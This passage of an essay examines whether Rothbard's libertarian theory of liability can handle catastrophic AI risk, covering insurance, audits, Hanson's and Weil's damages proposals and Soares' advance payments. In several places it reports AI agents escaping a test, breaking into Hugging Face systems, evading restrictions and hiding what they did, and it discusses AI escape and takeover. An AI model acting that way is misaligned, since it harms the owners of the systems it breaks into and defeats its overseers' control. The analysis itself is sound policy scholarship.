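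A data centre is in some ways like such a road. Many customers never receive a copy of the model, but send instructions to it in a data centre owned by the developer or a cloud company. If agents break into other people's computers from there, the victims could sue the data centre's owner, so he would want rules about what agents may do. He could refuse to run any agent that had not passed a safety test, or switch off agents that strayed from their tasks. No government would have to be involved. A developer that lets people download the model and run it at home would be in the carmaker's position, although a dangerous model is harder to control once thousands of people have copies.

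Rothbard said that only the person who commits an invasion is liable, but the road owner did not make the exhaust. Holding him liable seems to make him answer for what others do on his property. One could reply that the road owner controls who drives there, whereas the carmaker has no control after the sale. But Rothbard quoted with approval a legal writer who said that the control judges attributed to employers over their employees was "more or less fictitious". A data-centre owner with thousands of customers may have less control over each agent than a bus company has over its drivers.

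If the rule depends only on whose property the invasion comes from, it also makes too many parties liable. Signals from a data centre pass through cables owned by several other companies before they reach the victim. The last cable belongs to the victim's own internet provider, so by the reasoning used for the road, the attack came from the provider's property. To avoid holding the provider liable, a court would have to ask who knew about the attack and who could easily have stopped it. Those are sensible questions, but they belong to the law of negligence, which Rothbard wanted to abolish.

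### A threat to everyone?

Some researchers fear that an AI system far more capable than people could escape human control and kill everybody. A 2023 article in *TIME* magazine brought the subject to a wider public, and *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* appeared soon afterwards on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about this. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do roughly any mental work a person can. The post takes the average person's viewpoint and gives two main reasons for calling deployment aggression. AGI might cause human extinction, and even an obedient AGI might change the world in ways most people do not want and hand enormous power to whoever's values it serves.

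The second reason fails under Rothbard's theory. If AI systems outbid people for every job, the workers have lost what the razor-maker lost when a better blade came along. On his view, nobody has a right to keep the culture or the economy as it is. If the obedient AGI's owner used it to conquer other people by force, the aggression would be the conquest rather than the building of the AGI.

Readers of the post objected that the same argument would have condemned industrialisation, which also transformed the lives of people who never agreed to it. They added that technology has greatly improved human life, and that if a rival's progress counts as aggression, anyone has an excuse for attacking first. This is a good objection to the argument from unwanted change, but it is weaker against the argument from extinction, because steam engines could kill people nearby but not everyone at once.

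Rothbard's own words seem to rule out treating AI developers as aggressors for risking human extinction. In *The Ethics of Liberty* he warned against using force over threats that are "vague and future", and people who debate AI online have noticed that the danger from AGI is both. It is future because no existing system could cause extinction, and vague because nobody can say which system would escape, when, or how it would kill people. Some participants in these debates conclude that Rothbard's principle is at fault, because on almost any ordinary moral view, taking a large gamble with everyone's lives wrongs them.

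A danger can become clearer, however, without becoming immediate. The Hugging Face break-in in 2026 showed that AI agents can escape from a test and cooperate against their makers' wishes. A sceptic can no longer call this pure speculation, only point out that the agents did limited damage. But for Rothbard the danger would have to be immediate as well as clear, and the break-in does not show that an attack on everyone has begun.

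Another argument from these debates moves from ordinary self-defence to AI in small steps. Suppose you read in your neighbour Bob's diary that he plans to poison you, and then you see the poison arrive. Surely you may act before he puts it in your soup. Next, suppose Bob stacks dynamite against your wall and lays a fuse, but says it is only decoration. You may stop him before he lights it. Finally, suppose he is building a nuclear reactor in his garage. He means no harm, but he is far more confident in his skill than any reasonable person would be. If you could stop him in the second case, it seems you can stop him in the third, and an AI developer may be taking a similar gamble.

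Some steps in this argument are weaker than others. Rothbard might have rejected the diary case, because buying poison is preparation and not an overt act. He could have accepted the dynamite case, since Bob's story is hard to believe and the fuse needs only a match. In the reactor case, Bob sincerely expects nothing to happen, so the argument for stopping him has to be that a reasonable person would find the danger too great, and Rothbard rejected that standard. Engineers know a good deal about how reactors fail, but informed people disagree widely about whether advanced AI is likely to kill anyone, so even someone who accepts the argument about Bob may not know which AI developers it covers.

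### What the word would permit

On Rothbard's theory, people may use force against aggression. If training an AGI were an attack on everyone, anyone could use force to stop it, because Rothbard let people defend others as well as themselves. He also held that the victim of a personal attack may use deadly force. Taken literally, this view would allow anyone to attack a data centre or the researchers in it.

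Many people who want to stop AGI would be horrified by this conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the *TIME* article, rejects it in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He believes that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and he wants an international treaty that would confine all the chips needed for the largest AI systems to a limited number of supervised data centres. He admits that the treaty would depend on force, including, as a last resort, an airstrike on a data centre that defies it. But he distinguishes force that people can predict and avoid by obeying a known law from sudden violence by individuals. He also argues that individual violence would fail, because if one researcher or company disappeared, others would buy the same chips and carry on, and the cause would lose its public support.

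Yudkowsky describes himself as an old-fashioned libertarian and expects others like him to roll their eyes at his distinction. Rothbard would have rejected it, because he thought governments had no more right to use force than individuals. He also would not have accepted Yudkowsky's view that a product that endangers only its willing buyers is their own business, while one that can kill people on the other side of the planet is a matter for treaties. For Rothbard, a person on the other side of the planet has the same right not to be invaded as the buyer's neighbour, and fear of a future invasion gives neither of them a right to use force.

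If building AGI is aggression, Rothbard's theory therefore permits private individuals, as well as governments, to respond with force. The treaty is permissible only if private violence is also permissible in principle. Even then, anyone who killed a cleaner while attacking a data centre would be a murderer, since the cleaner attacked nobody. Rothbard's narrow definition of aggression looks better in this light, because it does not permit anyone to attack a laboratory over a prediction. Its serious drawback is that it also forbids the treaty, and people who resisted the treaty's inspectors by force would be acting in self-defence.

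One can avoid this choice by giving up Rothbard's assumption that public and private force must meet the same standard. There are good reasons to give it up when everyone is exposed to the same danger and nobody can be sure how great it is. If each person may use force based on his own estimate, the most frightened person decides for everyone, even if most people think the danger is small. A frightened minority must at least persuade others before it can get a law passed.

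### Audits before anyone is hurt

Governments have begun to pass laws of this kind. In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires audits of AI developers before any harm has occurred. In Florida, Uthmeier is asking a court to go further and stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that an outside party has approved.

Rothbard would have called such laws aggression. An audit requirement binds even developers whose agents have never entered anyone's computer, just as a building code binds builders who have harmed no one. He would have regarded an auditor who enters a laboratory against its owner's wishes as a trespasser. In his view, the break-in by OpenAI's agents entitles Hugging Face to damages and perhaps to an order that keeps those agents off its machines, but it does not entitle Illinois to inspect another developer.

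Rothbard would not have objected to the same audit if a contract required it. A data-centre owner could demand one before running a developer's agents, and so could an insurer or a large customer. This might achieve a good deal, particularly if the owner had to pay for break-ins that came from his machines. It would achieve least where a developer owns its data centre and uses its most capable models only internally, because no outside party could insist on an audit. OpenAI had never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

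After the break-in, OpenAI tightened its rules. For the most serious alerts, for example, staff are now supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also found that the agents' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT's customers, a precaution that had been available all along.

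Waiting for a victim before restraining a developer can leave most of the risk in place. Suppose that 20 developers run tests like OpenAI's, and that each has a 5 percent chance a year of causing a break-in, so that the expected number is one a year. After the first break-in, a court orders the developer responsible to take a precaution that cuts its risk a hundredfold. The expected number falls only to about 0.95 a year, because the other 19 carry on as before. If a law made all 20 take the same precaution, it would fall to 0.01.

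Rothbard could answer that a real law would work less well. Auditors might check the wrong things, and a developer that had passed its audit might use the certificate to escape paying its victims, as he said builders did. Those are fair warnings about how to write the law, but he would have opposed the audits even if they worked perfectly, because 19 of the 20 developers have not yet broken into anything.

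## What happens when a disaster leaves no one to sue?

In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, Rothbard holds that only the victim, the victim's heirs, or someone to whom the victim has transferred the claim may sue an alleged aggressor. Nobody may sue on behalf of society. If a murderer kills a hermit who has no heirs, nobody can sue the murderer unless the hermit had transferred his claims to someone, such as a protection agency. Transferring claims doesn't help if a disaster kills everyone, because the people at the agency are dead too.

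Extinction is only one of four ways in which a disaster can defeat this rule:

- Everyone may be dead, including the heirs.
- The loss may be so thinly spread that no victim would gain by suing.
- The victims may not be born yet, or nobody may know who they are.
- The wrongdoer may be unable to pay.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a billion phones and does $5 of damage to each. The total is $5 billion, but nobody hires a lawyer to recover $5. Rothbard's ban on binding class actions makes this worse, though his rule about assigns partly solves the problem by letting victims sell their claims. A company could buy the claims for $2 each and sue over all of them, if finding the owners and proving the break-ins cost it less than $3 per claim.

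If a company buries poison that will leak in a hundred years, it will mostly injure people who do not exist yet. They can sue once they are ill, but by then the company may have closed. If a disaster prevents future people from being born, they are not victims under Rothbard's theory, because they have no bodies or property to invade. Sometimes, as with Helen and the other cancer patients near the smelter, the victims are alive but no one can tell which of them the defendant injured.

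### What damages cannot repair

Restitution is simplest when the wrongdoer can return or replace what he took, as a thief can with a watch. A killer can only pay the victim's heirs. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor who wants to use tort law against catastrophic AI risk, says in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that courts do not count what a life was worth to the person who lost it. He calls this a quirk that the law should correct. Rothbard's courts might do better, because the heirs would inherit the victim's own claim, but the victim would still receive nothing.

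Irreversible harm also complicates Rothbard's argument that courts should risk allowing an aggressive act when they are unsure. A court that lets a burglar go for lack of evidence may convict him the next time, but if it lets someone go who then releases a plague that kills everyone, no court will be left to convict him. Waiting for better evidence can therefore do far more harm in one case than in another. This doesn't show that courts should act on slight evidence, because wrongful punishment can be irreversible too.

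### A firm that cannot pay

In 1986 Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed what he called the judgment-proof problem. People are judgment-proof if they could not pay the damages they might owe, so the threat of a lawsuit deters them less than it should.

Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion runs an AI system that has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The damage it expects to cause is:

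1% × $100 trillion = $1 trillion

But it can never pay more than it has, so the most it expects to pay is:

1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

If the disaster leaves no working courts, the firm expects to pay nothing, although its owners would lose the firm and perhaps their lives. Even if courts survive, the firm has no further financial reason to prevent damage beyond what it can pay. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so $100 trillion is equivalent to 10 million deaths. The firm's entire wealth would cover the first 100,000, and the other 9.9 million would add nothing to its bill. As Weil says in the AXRP interview, a company that killed a million people would go bankrupt, and its victims could never collect most of what it owed them.

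This also distorts the firm's choice of precautions. Suppose a precaution would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. It would reduce the expected damage by $100 billion but the firm's expected payment by only $1 billion, so the firm has no financial reason to spend more than that on it. Rothbard's strict liability does worse here than the negligence rule he wanted to abolish. If a court would treat the lack of this precaution as negligence, the firm could escape liability by taking it, and would have reason to spend up to $10 billion to do so. That advantage disappears if the court doesn't know which precautions to demand. Weil prefers strict liability for this reason. He doubts that anyone yet knows how to make advanced AI safe, and he wants developers to have to find out.

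Under Rothbard's view, the firm's owners could have to pay more. Shareholders normally lose only what they invested, but in a footnote to *Power and Market* Rothbard called limited liability for torts an illegitimate privilege. Suppose the shareholders have another $9 trillion between them and victims could take all of it. The firm and its owners would then expect to pay at most $100 billion, still a tenth of the expected damage. Rothbard would also have let courts make a wrongdoer work off what he owed, but an executive earning $10 million a year would need 10 million years to repay $100 trillion.

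### Can insurance fill the gap?

The usual remedy for judgment-proof firms is liability insurance, which makes more money available and gives the insurer a reason to watch the policyholder. Rothbard accepted insurance as long as it was voluntary, but the firm in the example would not choose to buy it. Full cover would cost at least $1 trillion, which is the damage the firm expects to cause, while without cover the firm expects to pay only $10 billion. A firm therefore has less reason to insure the further its potential damage exceeds what it can pay.

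In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) concludes that AI developers will probably not buy the right insurance unless the law makes them. (Trout works for a company that insures AI.) He explains that insurance creates moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else will pay for their accidents, but that insurers can also inspect their customers, charge reckless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. In some industries this has made people safer, while in others insurers have competed by underpricing risks or have encouraged superficial compliance. Trout would require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes only, ideally through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. He would not let a developer insure itself through a subsidiary.

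Even compulsory insurance has a limit. Weil says that policies now tend to stop at around $10 billion, though his paper assumed that developers might insure themselves for up to $1 trillion. A $10 billion policy would cover one ten-thousandth of the damage in the example. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a limit on the largest possible loss among the traditional conditions for insuring a risk. Human extinction breaks this condition, yet an insurer could promise any sum for it and charge almost nothing, because no one would be left to make a claim.

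*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests several ways to raise more money. Like Trout, it favours a mutual. It also suggests catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a good return, but investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. A third option is to make the rest of the industry pay any victims whom a bankrupt developer can't. A Rothbardian could accept the mutual and the bonds as long as nobody had to take part, but not the shared liability, which would make a careful developer pay for a careless one's invasion. Even with shared liability, ten developers worth $1 trillion each could contribute only $10 trillion, a tenth of the damage in the example.

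### Paying people before the disaster

Nate Soares, a researcher who believes that advanced AI may well kill everyone, argued in 2023 that developers should pay for the danger in advance. He called this "apocalypse insurance", but the money would go directly to everyone the developer puts at risk, in exchange for their permission. A developer that could not pay would have to stop. Soares thinks libertarians should agree, because he regards gambling with other people's lives as a kind of theft if the gambler cannot cover the losses. He doesn't expect any country to adopt the idea, and in practice he wants governments to halt AI development until AI is much better understood.

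If developers pay in advance, people receive the money while they are alive, and a developer cannot avoid paying by going bankrupt afterwards. Advance payment also removes the need for a billion small lawsuits, though someone would still have to send out a great many small payments. It doesn't help people not yet born, since, as Soares recognised, it is unclear who could accept money for them.

One of his readers estimated the cost. The reader took a forecast of 0.38 percent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, valued the world at twenty years of its output, and spread the payments over the 77 years left in the century. With world output at about $100 trillion a year, this gives:

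0.38% × 20 × $100 trillion ÷ 77 ≈ $99 billion a year

The reader's figure of about $100 billion is therefore right, and it comes to roughly $12 a year for each person on Earth. But it relies on a dated forecast from a 2022 tournament, held before the release of ChatGPT. Forecasters with good records put the risk at 0.38 percent, and AI specialists put it at about 3 percent. At 3 percent, developers would owe about $780 billion a year. The reader also admitted that the sum counts output but not lives. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, the original 0.38 percent comes to about $4 trillion a year, or nearly $500 a person.

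This range shows why critics complained that nobody agrees on the probability. Insurers can price car accidents because they have records of millions of them, but no such records exist for AI destroying the world. Somebody would have to choose a number, and critics feared that whoever chose it could use that power to shut down any activity they disliked. On the reader's figures, even a one-in-25-million chance of ending the world would cost a person about $1 million a year, so an official could ruin a small laboratory by assigning it a tiny probability of disaster.

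Soares suggested that developers might pay partly with a share of the wealth their AI would create. This makes the scheme affordable but defeats much of its purpose, because a developer could promise everyone a share of its future profits, carry on as before, and never have to pay if the AI killed everyone.

Other people might refuse any payment. One critic said he would accept a 16 percent risk of death for $1 million, but if he already had $50 million, no sum would be enough. If only one person in a million felt that way about the risk from AI, 8,000 people would refuse. Rothbard would let the farmer beside the railway stop the smoke for good if he would not accept it at any price. If developing AI were an invasion of everyone, a single refusal could stop it everywhere. But Rothbard did not think a risk was an invasion, so the developer could go ahead even if all 8 billion people refused.

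A Rothbardian could let developers offer the payments, and could boycott those that did not. Soares says he would prefer such a boycott to government force. But a boycott would work only if nearly everyone who sells chips, electricity or labour took part, because a developer needs only one willing supplier of each.

### Charging more for smaller disasters

Two other proposals avoid the problem of dead plaintiffs by using lawsuits over smaller disasters, which leave both victims and courts behind. The economist Robin Hanson put forward the simpler one in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so fast that its owners lose control. Hanson expects that for every disaster of this kind there would be many near misses, such as an AI that tried to hide its plans but failed. He would make owners strictly liable for the harm in these cases, require them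 to carry insurance, and set the damages by a formula:

D = (M + H) × F^N

Here D is what the owner owes and H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed sum above zero, F is a multiplier above one, and lawmakers would choose both. N is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that helped to cause the harm:

- The AI was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
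- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owner monitored it negligently.
- Its values had changed greatly.
- It fought its owner for control of itself.
- It stole other people's property.

Suppose that the break-in at Hugging Face did $10 million of harm, that M is $1 million and that F is 3. Five of the signs arguably apply, since OpenAI's software acted as an agent, could do many kinds of task, tried to hide what it had done, was poorly monitored, and took private data. The damages would be $11 million × 3^5, or about $2.7 billion. If the court decided that slipping past OpenAI's restrictions also amounted to fighting for control, the damages would triple to about $8 billion.

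Hanson told Weil that he wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil replies in the AXRP interview that the formula is fairly arbitrary and that several of the signs are matters of degree. The example supports him, since a single doubtful yes or no changes the result by more than $5 billion.

A commenter on a LessWrong post also called *Foom Liability* raised a more basic objection, that liability is for harms, not risks, and that extinction would leave nobody with standing to sue. Another commenter answered that the rule would apply only after an AI had hurt someone. For instance, a developer that lets an AI send emails without supervision makes fraud easier now and might make an engineered pandemic easier later. If the developer has to pay heavily for the fraud, it has a reason to supervise the emails, which reduces both dangers.

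This answer also meets Rothbard's demand for a real victim, but he would have objected to the amount. In *The Ethics of Liberty*, he argued that punishment must be proportional to the crime, so a thief should give back what he stole and lose about as much again. By that rule, $10 million of damage justifies a judgment of around $20 million, not $2.7 billion. Hanson added in 2024 that the victims should keep only part of the money, with the rest going to a much more diffuse recipient. This makes sense because a company that stood to gain billions from a break-in might neglect its security. But Rothbard denied that anyone except the victim had a claim, and a payment to a diffuse recipient looks very much like a fine paid to society.

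### Weil's punitive damages

Weil's proposal uses an estimate of the risk instead of Hanson's list of warning signs. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the harm we should expect from AI would come from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He would therefore have courts add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when an AI causes a smaller accident that could have gone much worse. American courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they may exceed ordinary damages.

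In one of Weil's examples, a system might kill a million people, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, or wipe out humanity, with a probability of one in a million. At $10 million a life, the expected harm has two parts:

1/10,000 × 1 million × $10 million = $1 billion

1/1,000,000 × 8 billion × $10 million = $80 billion

The developer will take enough care only if it expects to pay about $81 billion for these risks. But it pays only if a smaller accident happens first. If the chance of one is 1 in 10, the punitive award must be ten times as large, or $810 billion, because nine times out of ten the developer will pay nothing. If the chance is 1 in 100, the award must be $8.1 trillion, and a developer worth $1 trillion is judgment-proof again. Weil's method therefore works much better when serious dangers produce frequent small accidents.

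The small accidents must also have the same causes as the large ones. A developer that feared punitive damages might train its AI never to make minor mistakes, while leaving it just as likely to do something catastrophic. To prevent this, Weil wants courts to ask how much the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have reduced the larger danger. Courts would award high punitive damages only where the same precautions would have done both.

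Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts can do this. Accidents that reveal a larger danger may be hard to find, and different juries would estimate that danger very differently. Trout thinks a developer might then decide that good lawyers were a safer investment than good engineers. He adds that the proposal has no precedent and might be unconstitutional. Weil answers in the interview that juries' estimates can be inaccurate as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because the incentive depends on the payment a developer expects on average. That is a reasonable defence of the incentive, but it would not have satisfied Rothbard, who wanted proof beyond a reasonable doubt in every case. A probability like one in a million can hardly meet that standard. He would also have said that the award punishes the developer for deaths that never happened.

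A developer may also not believe that its AI is dangerous. Weil would make insurance compulsory, because an insurer loses money if it is too optimistic. The LessWrong post is more modest, and its author guesses that liability would supply about a tenth of the ideal incentive. But he or she worries less about developers that knowingly gamble with extinction than about overconfident ones that would still respond to a large bill for a medium-sized accident. The author suggests requiring $10 billion to $100 billion of cover, and gives the idea a 5 percent chance of making an important difference to safety.

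Weil has kept all these elements. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes his plan as strict liability, insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. The insurance requirements and punitive damages conflict to some extent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that insurers would find it easier to cover AI developers if the law limited or barred punitive damages, but Weil wants more of them.

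### The state as insurer

Trout's own solution in 2024 was a government insurance programme. Developers would pay a fee, based on the estimated risk, each time they trained a model above a certain size. The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, the government would pay experts more for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted. The fees would help fund safety research.

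A judgment-proof developer still has to pay the fee, because it is due before anything goes wrong. The fee also doesn't depend on a surviving plaintiff, though Trout admits in a footnote that governments, too, are judgment-proof against extinction. In that case, the fee is meant to make developers careful, not to compensate anyone. For catastrophes that people survive, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that a state-backed scheme may leave the public with the losses while developers keep the profits.

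Rothbard would have rejected the programme as a tax on people who had invaded no one. The programme would also make taxpayers cover losses that the fees did not, and he held that no group may force another to take on its risks.

### What can a Rothbardian offer instead?

A Rothbardian can point out that lawsuits are not the only protection the doctrine allows. Another footnote to the 1982 article says that people may use force against an overt act aimed at someone else, and that victims may pay others to defend them. They can also make contracts that demand care. The two remedies help with different parts of the problem:

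| Problem | Defence against an overt act | Insurance and contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone would be dead | Helps if someone notices the attack in time | Helps only by making the disaster less likely |
| The loss is thinly spread | Helps, since one defender can protect everybody | Helps little, since each person has little reason to negotiate |
| The victims are unborn or unknown | Helps, since the defender need not know whom he is saving | Does not help, since they cannot sign anything |
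| The wrongdoer cannot pay | Helps, since force does not depend on his wealth | Helps up to the amount of the cover |

Defence looks much the better of the two, but nobody is allowed to use it until the overt act has begun. That may be soon enough for a slow attack, but an AI might be faster, or its attack might go unrecognised. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face about eleven days after they first took over someone else's application. If agents like these had been releasing a plague, that delay might have been too long.

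Detecting AI attacks also requires funding. Suppose a worldwide detection system costs $8 billion a year, or $1 a person. Everyone benefits whether or not they contribute, so many people will leave it to others. Rothbard would not have let anyone force them to pay. A few rich people or large insurers might still find it worthwhile to fund the whole system, so people's refusal to contribute would not necessarily prevent it from being funded.

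Contracts best protect people who have something the developer wants. A bank can refuse to use an AI agent unless the developer is insured, and an insurer can require tests before it agrees to provide cover. But the bank will mainly ask for protection against its own losses. A farmer on another continent who buys nothing from the developer can't make such demands, even though a disaster that harms the bank could also kill him.

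Rothbard's most general reply is that a state with the power to prevent such disasters would itself be a danger. It could use its inspectors against political opponents, or take the most powerful AI systems for its own army. It would often be judgment-proof too, because a government that wrongs its citizens pays them, if it pays at all, out of their own taxes. These dangers are a good reason to limit what inspectors may do and to let courts review their decisions. But the reply solves none of the four problems, since it provides neither a plaintiff nor the money to pay one. It supports leaving developers alone only if the state's new powers would be more dangerous than the AI systems they were meant to control.
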